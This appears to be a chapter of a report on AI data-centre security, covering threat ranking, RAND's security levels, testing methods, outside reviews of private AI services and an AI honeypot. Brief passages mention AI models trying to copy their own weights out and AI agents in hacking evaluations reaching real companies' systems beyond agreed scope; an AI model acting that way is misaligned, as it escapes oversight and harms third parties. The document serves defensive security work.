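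The team can make more progress by calculating how likely theft must be to change its decisions. Theft outranks the gateway breach if its yearly chance is above 0.2%, and the $3 million control pays for itself if that chance is above 0.3%. People who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree that it is above both thresholds.

Splitting the estimate into parts also helps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) builds each scenario from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. At the example hub, five groups that each attack once every two years, with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, would give the 0.5% estimate. If one expert puts the chance of success at 0.02% and another at 2%, that disagreement accounts for the whole range from 0.05% to 5%, and they can debate the hub's defences instead of theft in general.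 The paper's case for publishing very uncertain numbers is that they let experts find exactly where they disagree.

The $2 billion damage figure overstates the operator's loss, because most of the damage would fall on the model's owner. If the operator would only have to pay a $50 million contract penalty, its expected loss from theft is $250,000 a year, and theft drops to the bottom of its list of threats. Some of the harm may not reach either company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on securing weights, gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in a model for use in a war, which costs the company nothing in peacetime. He concludes that companies left to themselves will spend less on security than society needs.

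### Ranking by attacker

In the second method, capability targeting, the team chooses a type of attacker, such as RAND's OC3 (ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million), lists every way such a group could reach the weights, and closes them all. This method doesn't require an estimate of the yearly chance of theft.

Every route needs closing because attackers choose which one to use. Suppose the example hub has five routes: a flaw in the inference server, a stolen administrator's password, a poorly guarded backup, a path from the rented servers to the scheduler, and a technician who takes bribes. Suppose each gives the group a 30% chance of success, and the group will try only one. Closing four of the five leaves the chance at 30%, because the group can use the fifth. Counting each repair as removing a fifth of the risk would wrongly give an 80% improvement.

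It is also easier to judge whether ten skilled people could defeat a particular lock in a few months, which testers can check, than to estimate how often anyone will try.

However, choosing an attacker still involves an implicit estimate of the missing number. A team that prepares for OC3 but not OC4 has decided that theft by a state is too unlikely, or too expensive to prevent, and it may not have written down why. The method also doesn't cover threats without an attacker, such as honest customers overloading the hub or a pump failing by itself. Nor does it help a team that can afford only two of the five repairs this year decide which two to make.

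I would not expect a hub to use either method for everything.

 

Expected loss works well for frequent events with good records, such as overloads, stolen keys and hardware failures, and for deciding how much spare capacity to buy. Capability targeting suits rare, deliberate attacks that do irreversible damage. The example hub could set an attacker level to defend against for the weights and the control plane, rank everything else by expected loss, and use rough costs to order the work within the chosen level. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler starting point for smaller teams. It provides safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life, and a team selects among them according to its most relevant risks.

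### What SL1 to SL5 require

RAND's five security levels turn capability targeting into lists of controls. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security reviews | Not specified |
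| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them, decoy systems, elite outside testers | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, repeated trial thefts | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, mathematically verified hardware, supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

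The definition of SL5 is worded more cautiously than those of SL1 to SL4. Systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

Much of the rising cost comes from adding layers of defence. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If the attacker has a 1% chance of recruiting an administrator who can switch off every layer, the overall chance of a breach can't fall below 1%, however many layers the site adds.

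RAND says the lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The levels also cover only the copying of weights, so a site could meet SL3 with no spare capacity and no plan for a fire. They leave out other secrets, such as research ideas that a person can memorize and take away, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created five parallel levels for these ideas, with 44 attack methods.

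### Three designs from 2026

Three documents published in 2026 develop parts of this scale in much more detail:

| | RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) | Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The most advanced states |
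| Scope | Weights, against 31 attack methods | Weights, research, and data entering or leaving an AI company's models | Trained models answering requests |
| Main measures | 262 controls | Isolated network, weight enclaves, capped output, vetted staff | Strict separation, one-way links, few functions |
| Cost in time or convenience | Six to 12 months, in stages | Buildings and chips planned years ahead | Limited connections, fixed software, restricted entry |
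| Maturity | Published framework | Version 0.1, covering only slow-to-build measures | Design ready for detailed work and prototypes |

The SL3 framework adapts its controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many operators already use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends the same approach after comparing widely used standards with the needs of AI training sites. It finds that much of the standards' content still applies, but that they don't treat checkpoints as portable copies of a model and that they rely on inspection points that the fast networks between accelerators lack. That analysis covers sites with one owner and one tenant, so a shared hub would need further changes.

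The SL5 draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project of security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and former officials. The draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only tested and signed programs can run there, and hardware caps the data going out. Anything over the cap has to leave on encrypted disks. The enclaves are part of a bigger network with no outside connections, where researchers can run experiments under looser controls.

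The example hub couldn't meet this draft's requirements while selling access to the public, because the draft allows no publicly accessible components. Thiergart and colleagues are planning for an AI company whose models do most of their valuable work on its own research. Their output cap also depends on a model being much larger than the answers it has to send out, which isn't true of the example hub.

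Screening would be another obstacle. The draft requires outside data to wait in a separate area until software has checked it for hidden attacks, with people reviewing the doubtful cases. Every prompt sent to a hub is outside data. If the software flagged one in 1,000 of the example hub's 147 million daily requests, and one person could review 200 a day, reviewing them all would take about 735 people. The draft lets organisations review a sample instead, but customers would still have to wait for the software check.

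RAND's secure inference data centre is closer to what a hub does. It uses data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. An outsider who attacks through a diode gets no reply by the same route. Customers need answers, so some data must still leave by another path, which needs its own egress limit. The design keeps each component small enough for engineers to apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component follows its specification.

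These sites run fixed software, which would be difficult for a hub that changes its models and serving software every few weeks. RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An operator might build one small site of this kind for government customers and keep its ordinary hub at SL3.

### Objections and replies

People often complain that the higher levels slow research. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so a researcher who wants to examine a model's weights has to get each program tested and signed before running it. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

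The Task Force and Nevo reply that companies need the option of SL5 but don't have to use it until a model becomes important enough. The draft's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months.

This addresses the complaint about speed better than the one about money, because companies must order suitable buildings and chips years before they know whether they will need them. If a company discovers a dangerous ability only after training, the model's weights also stay under weaker protection for up to six months, and anyone who copies them in that time will still have them after protection improves. Nevo's proposed pilot sites, which would run inference but not large training jobs, could house the weights in an emergency and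 shorten the wait.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Spread over 20 years, $20 billion comes to $1 billion a year before running costs, which is ten times the highest estimate of the example hub's expected loss from theft. The comparison is rough because such facilities would hold far more than one hub's model, but it suggests why a single company would hesitate to build them. Nevo wants the US government to own the facilities and pay for them as a matter of national security.

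Many of the controls have also never run together at this scale. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough to stop foreign intelligence services, and whether any software can reliably detect hidden attacks in data. They also note that current accelerators can't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Their first version doesn't include specific measures against AI models that try to copy themselves out, though they expect later versions to.

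RAND's position seems to have changed. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible at the time, and in 2026 it wrote that secure inference data centres can be built with proven technologies. The two statements may be compatible, because in 2024 RAND doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products, whereas the 2026 design uses purpose-built parts and very limited connections. But a site built with proven technologies could still be insecure as a whole, which is presumably why RAND wants prototypes first.

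For a hub's customers, the most important objection to these documents is that they contain little about availability. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the service. The SL5 draft lists availability as a goal but adds no guidance to NIST's controls for backup and recovery. Some of its measures make outages more likely. For example, it requires two encryption devices from different makers, in series, on every link between buildings. If each device works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link's expected downtime rises from about nine hours a year with one device to more than 17 with two. The complete standard is meant to build on existing government baselines, which do cover recovery, so later versions may fill part of this gap.

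For the example hub, SL3 is a sensible target for the 200 model servers and the stored weights. RAND advises organisations to finish one level before starting the next, except for measures with long lead times. The operator could therefore plan now for two SL4 measures, hardware limits on output and confidential computing, because both affect which equipment it buys. The operator would still need a separate budget for spare capacity.

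### What developers claim and what the rules require

No major developer's published commitments amount to SL5. Nevo reads Google DeepMind's 2025 framework as promising only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would not protect them against insiders or criminal syndicates. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, he found no concrete security commitments for models that raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Anthropic aimed its May 2025 measures at non-state attackers. These policies change often, so a hub's team should check the current version before relying on one.

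IAPS judges that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Binding rules mostly leave the level of protection to the developer:

- **The EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, asks them to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This is capability targeting, with the company choosing how far to go.
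- **California's SB 53** requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. They can be fined for not following it, but the law sets no minimum level.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also places safety and reporting duties on large developers.

IAPS's *Scaling Securely* cites a proposal for one reporting format that would satisfy all three regimes when companies report the risks of using their models internally.

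These duties fall on the model's developer. They would affect the example hub's operator mainly through its contract with the model's owner, who can't secure the "physical infrastructure" without the operator's help. The contract should therefore specify the security level, who pays for it and what evidence the operator must provide.

### Who checks the claims

No official body certifies RAND's levels, so a company's announcement that it has reached SL3 is only its own claim. The SL5 draft has a similar weakness. Its building rules are based on those for US government rooms that hold secret intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, can approve the result.

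Outside audits exist for general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that the common standards weren't designed for AI training. Even a genuine certificate can therefore barely cover checkpoints or the network between accelerators. A customer should ask which machines the auditor examined and against which list of controls.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance systems, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to compare four ways of governing AI security:

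| Approach | Who has to comply | Outside checks | Likely security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and government break-in tests | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Regular audits by an independent assessor | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Regular audits by an independent assessor | Medium to low |
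| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None required | Low |

The first approach puts the heaviest burden on companies, and Mitch and colleagues think it makes most sense for policymakers who believe AI could cause catastrophic harm. An industry scheme would probably set lower standards to attract members, though its rules might fit real operations better. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, because none of these systems exists yet for AI in the form they describe.

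Technical evidence could make outside checks rely less on occasional visits. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes linking the attestations of individual machines with tamper-evident cameras and entry logs, then letting third parties check the combined record. At the example hub, the model's owner could use this record to confirm that only approved software had run on the 200 model servers and that nobody had opened one without permission.

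## Testing the threat model

An auditor can confirm that the example hub has an egress limit, but the team needs tests to find out whether the limit would stop a thief. The team also has to test the threat model itself, which may leave out a route or depend on an assumption that is no longer true. A good result on one of these checks is little evidence about the others. All figures for the example hub are again illustrative.

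| Question | How the answer could be no at the example hub | Ways to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does each control work? | Somebody added an exception to the egress limit for a repair and never removed it | Configuration checks, isolation and load tests, a staged theft |
| Does the model include every route? | Nobody drew the nightly backup link | Testers who choose their own route, outside reviews, decoys, incident reports |
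| Are the assumptions still true? | The landlord's new contractor can enter the server hall alone | Failover drills, regular checks of contracts and equipment, news of attacks elsewhere |

Tests of individual controls can't reveal a missing route, because the testers work from the team's own list.

### Six tests, from cheapest to most expensive

| Test | Passes if | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
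| Configuration checks | Every forbidden connection and login fails | Full output, date, software versions, list of machines |
| Two-tenant isolation tests | One tenant finds no trace of the other's planted data | Planted data, response times, bills, which server answered |
| Load tests with long outputs | Other customers' waits stay within the promised limit | Tokens, cache memory and waiting times for each account |
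| Failover drills | Priority customers have service again within the promised time | Timed log of failures and manual steps |
| Staged theft | The transfer stops before 1% of a dummy file has left | Byte counts at both ends, times of alarms and responses |
| Full red team | The testers miss their goal, or staff detect and remove them first | Every route they tried or abandoned, and what the defenders saw |

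A configuration check should attempt the forbidden action, because a setting can look right and have no effect. At the example hub, a script on each of the 50 rented servers could try to reach all 200 model servers and all 250 management controllers, which makes 22,500 quick attempts. It would miss any machine that isn't in the inventory. The script should also try a connection that the rules allow. If that one fails too, the script is probably broken, and the other failures don't show that the rules work. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) calls attempting forbidden actions negative testing, and concludes that it could have caught many of the flaws the company found in a Meta service.

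To find out whether two accounts share a cache, the operator can send the same long random text from one account and then the other, as Sun and colleagues did with gateways. A fast first token on the second account, or cached tokens on its bill, would suggest that they do. Every trial needs new text. The operator should also send a text twice from one account to confirm that the test can detect caching.

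A test for a shared cache can miss a leak if its two requests go to different servers. If the example hub assigned requests to its 200 model servers at random, the second request would reach the same server as the first once in 200 tries, and 30 trials would have only a 14% chance of exposing a shared cache. The operator should send both requests to the same server, or run about 600 trials for a 95% chance. On rented servers, a tester can plant recognisable data in memory, on disks and in firmware settings, then search for it as the next tenant, although a clean result applies only to the places searched.

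A load test can repeat the attack that would use up the hub's spare capacity, with 15 extra requests a second, each producing a 20,000-token answer. The operator could take ten model servers out of normal service and send them simulated traffic at a twentieth of the usual volume, plus 0.75 long requests a second. At 50 tokens a second, each long answer takes almost seven minutes, and the pressure on memory grows until it finishes, so a five-minute test would end too early. Testing ten servers also does not cover the gateway and the scheduler, which handle traffic for the whole site.

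In a failover drill, staff cut off one site and move its work to the others. A successful drill at night, when the operator will prefer to run it, proves little about the daytime. If all three sites were running at 50% of capacity, the two survivors would rise to 75%, but at the normal daytime load they would need 105% of their capacity. A daytime drill therefore has to include turning some customers away. Staff should cut the network links without warning rather than shut the site down in an orderly way, because programs get no time to save their work in a real fire. They should also confirm that logins, keys and egress limits still work at the surviving sites.

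To stage a theft, the operator creates a 1 TB file of random numbers with the same format and protections as the weights. A tester who controls one model server then tries to send the file to an outside machine. Using the real weights would be reckless because a mistake could lead to an actual theft.

The speed of the transfer determines which control the test covers. Sending 1% of the file, or 10 GB, would take less than a second over an uncapped 100-gigabit link, a little over two hours in the gap between normal traffic and the egress limit, and about four days hidden in 1% of the hub's text. An operator that tests only the fast transfer checks its limit but not its monitoring. The result is also misleading if staff know the date, or if the file has a label that the alarms look for.

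A red team is a group of testers who act as attackers and choose their own methods. If they start from the internet, they may spend the whole budget trying to get past the gateway and never test anything behind it. The operator can instead give them a starting point, such as full control of one rented server, and a goal, such as reading the dummy weights. The test then doesn't show how hard that starting point is to reach. It also doesn't cover anything the operator put off limits, which often includes bribery and other companies' systems.

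For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts which AI security work would be most cost-effective. Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second. The paper discloses that Gekker works for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from the recommendation. The need for specifications is still plausible, because "red team" could currently mean two people for a week or ten people for three months.

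### What failed attacks prove

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate that *n* failures leave open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Thirty failures therefore leave a success rate of up to about 10% open. A handy approximation is 3/*n*.

| Failed attempts | Highest success rate still open |
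|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. If it were 9.5%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of getting in.

Attack attempts in a test are rarely independent. One tester who tries 30 small variations of the same idea may have made only five attempts that could fail for different reasons, and five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the earlier attempts were against a different system. The example hub changes its serving software every few weeks, so it can't simply add up failed attempts over a year.

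The formula's estimate does not apply to attackers stronger than the testers. Thirty attempts at the OC2 level may have failed because no tester knew of a flaw that an OC3 group would find or buy. Another 270 attempts by the same people would narrow the estimate for OC2 but would not reduce the uncertainty about OC3.

The same calculation applies to alarms. If staff stop all ten staged thefts, they might still miss up to 26% of similar attempts. By contrast, one successful attack proves that a route exists, even if the testers can't repeat it.

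### Outside reviews of private AI services

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that processes personal data on remote AI servers and is meant to keep that data from the company's staff. Outside researchers have published detailed reviews of all three.

In the first half of 2025, two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, reviewed Meta's service, which summarises WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits reported its findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's review of Google's service. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of Apple's service by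 university researchers, who took apart the software on Apple's devices.

| Review | Effort | Findings and fixes | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, Meta | 12 engineer-weeks | 28 findings, eight of high severity; 16 resolved, four partly, eight not | Physical attacks, other companies' software, a full analysis of the software running the model |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta | 115 person-days | 21 findings; 16 fixed, one not, four accepted as risks | Other companies' services, software the system depends on |
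| Anderson and colleagues, Google | 100 person-days | Timing leaks, denial of service and a protocol weakness, all rated low; Google was working on fixes | The confidential computing platform, phone apps |
| Dittmar and colleagues, Apple | Not stated | Access checks weaker than documented | Direct inspection of Apple's running servers |

Several of the serious faults at Meta were in attestation. The servers loaded some settings after the hardware had measured the software, so a malicious insider could have used them to add hostile code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Phones also accepted old attestation documents, so someone who stole a document and its matching keys could have impersonated the server indefinitely. Meta fixed both faults. A team that lists attestation as a control should test it by altering every input that the hardware doesn't measure and by replaying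 an old document.

Trail of Bits wrote in its 2026 summary that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. The table of fixes in the full review lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. A customer should read that table as well as the summary.

The two reviews of Meta differed on physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as public logs identified the approved machines. Hess and colleagues recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers and records of who had handled each processor. The TEE.fail attack, published two months after both reports, supports the second recommendation, because a list of approved machines wouldn't exclude a server that an insider had opened in Meta's own building.

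Google states that an external auditor validated that its system design "meets strict privacy and security guidelines". Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gave users strong protection from malicious insiders, but wrote that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose users' data. They checked some claims only by watching a shared-screen demonstration in which Google's staff crashed three programs to show that none saved its memory. They recommended dynamic testing, or testing the system while it runs.

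In response to the finding about timing leaks, Google said that traffic from many users creates too much noise for an attacker to match requests to people. This depends on how busy the service is, so the team should test the claim during the quietest hour.

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the documented protocol and that answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. However, access tokens that Apple calls "one-time" worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted combinations of tokens from different devices, although the documentation describes a check against this. They also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code. An attacker would still have needed a valid token to make a request. The researchers found these gaps by sending requests that should have failed, and reading the documentation and code would not have revealed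 them. According to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*, researchers at Ohio State University separately found a way to steal and reuse tokens.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invites anyone to inspect the system and provides a virtual environment for doing so. This inspection can find flaws after a fixed review ends. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a now-fixed flaw in the server software that could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged position on the network. Cyber Security News describes outside research that located the flaw in the first program to start on each server.

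Even the larger reviews were small compared with a determined attack. RAND's OC3 allows for roughly ten people working for three months. That is about 650 working days, more than five times the effort of the largest review. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewers at Meta had the source code and help from the company's engineers.

Audits have similar limits. Apple publishes an outside auditor's reports on Private Cloud Compute under criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. The criteria don't include availability, so customers can't use the reports to judge how well the service would survive the loss of a site.

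### What attackers did to a decoy

A honeypot is a decoy with no real users, so almost anyone who contacts it is scanning or attacking. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe one called InferD in a paper dated November 2026. They ran it on a single server for eight weeks between May and July, where it imitated 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. InferD used prepared answers instead of a model, and it recorded attackers' commands without running them.

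The decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Hammouchi and Lenzini had designed it for five kinds of attacker:

| Expected attacker | What InferD recorded |
|---|---|
| Scanners that probe every machine they can reach | 71% of addresses sent a single request |
| People or programs cataloguing models and versions | 64% of requests were for a list of models or the service's front page |
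| Users of stolen keys | No use of the planted keys |
| Attackers exploiting a particular flaw | 601 requests from three addresses, carrying two versions of one credential-stealing program |
| AI agents working through several steps | No such sessions |

The zeros are weak evidence because Hammouchi and Lenzini hadn't left the planted keys where thieves would find them. A capable agent could also have asked a question with a checkable answer, realised that no model was there and left. Since the most capable visitors are the most likely to leave early, we can't apply the 3/*n* approximation to the 2,342 addresses and conclude that at most 0.13% of attackers are such agents. Hammouchi and Lenzini present the eight weeks as a trial of the tool and make no claims about attacks in general.

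The 601 requests are more useful. They were attempts to misuse LiteLLM's function for testing connections. The second version of the program appeared three days after the first and supported more cloud systems, so somebody was still developing it. The program would have returned any stolen keys inside the gateway's normal reply, where an alarm for unusual outgoing connections would have missed them.

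Testing could correct the example hub's threat model. Suppose the team had listed key theft through the gateway and named egress monitoring as the way to detect it. The threat model would include the right attack route, but the control wouldn't cover it. The team should restrict the test function and inspect its replies, then plant a fake key and try to retrieve it.

The team can also use attack counts to correct its estimates. It assumed four overloads a year when it ranked the threats. If overloads happened independently at that average rate, nine or more would occur in only about 2% of years, so nine in the first year would suggest that the estimate was too low. Nine overloads from one campaign would be weaker evidence, because they would share a cause.

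### Testing while tenants use the system

Some tests need the real site, where a mistake can harm tenants who never agreed to take part. The operator can use contracts to get permission in advance for routine tests that avoid tenants' data. It should ask separately before testing a rented server, and it may also need consent from the model's owner, the landlord and any company whose network the test crosses. Testers should use their own accounts and planted data. If they see a customer's prompt, they should stop, copy nothing and report it.

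During a test, the network should block every destination except a short list, using equipment that neither the testers nor their AI agents can change. Telling testers to stay inside the agreed area isn't enough, especially when AI agents do the testing. In 2026, evaluations of models' hacking abilities reached real companies' systems more than once, and the break-in at Hugging Face began this way. InferD used a simple form of network blocking in which the operating system's kernel dropped any new outgoing connection from the decoy, so a bug couldn't turn the decoy into a tool for attacking others. Before a test, staff should check the block by trying to reach an outside machine that the operator owns.

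The operator should also write stopping rules and give someone on duty the power to end the test without asking the testers. The example hub might stop when:

- test traffic goes to an address that isn't on the list, even if the network blocks it
- a tester sees any tenant's data
- other customers' average wait for the first token doubles
- nobody can explain an alarm within ten minutes.

An unexplained alarm should end the test by default. The alert at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in did not. A real intruder could also go unnoticed if staff dismiss every alarm as part of the exercise, so testers need to log their actions as they go, and someone on duty must be able to check alarms against that log.

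### When to revise the model

A test result applies to the system as it was on that day. The team should revise the model at fixed intervals, and also after any of these changes:

| Change | What to examine again at the example hub |
|---|---|
| New modality, such as images | Media decoders, normal outgoing traffic, the egress limit and the staged theft |
| New type of tenant, such as customers who upload their own models | The list of attackers, isolation between tenants, and permission for tests |
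| New hardware or a new company looking after it | Attestation, clearing of memory between tenants, physical access and suppliers |
| An incident at the site or a similar one | The missing route or false assumption, and every control that should have stopped it |

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run new AI work on Google Cloud in collaboration with Google and NVIDIA, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. A threat model that assumed Apple's chips in Apple's data centres would need new entries for NVIDIA's hardware and for Google's staff and buildings.

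Someone judging another organisation's threat model can ask:

- Does the drawing match the machines and connections that exist today?
- Which attackers does the organisation not try to stop, and who accepted that risk?
- Who tested each important control, when, and from what starting point?
- What did outside reviewers leave out, and has anyone else examined it?
- Which findings remain open, and does the fix table agree with the public summary?
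- Does the model cover outages as well as theft?
- Which assumptions depend on another company, and when did someone last check them?
- What did the team change after its most recent failed test or incident? A team that can't name anything has probably not tested very hard.
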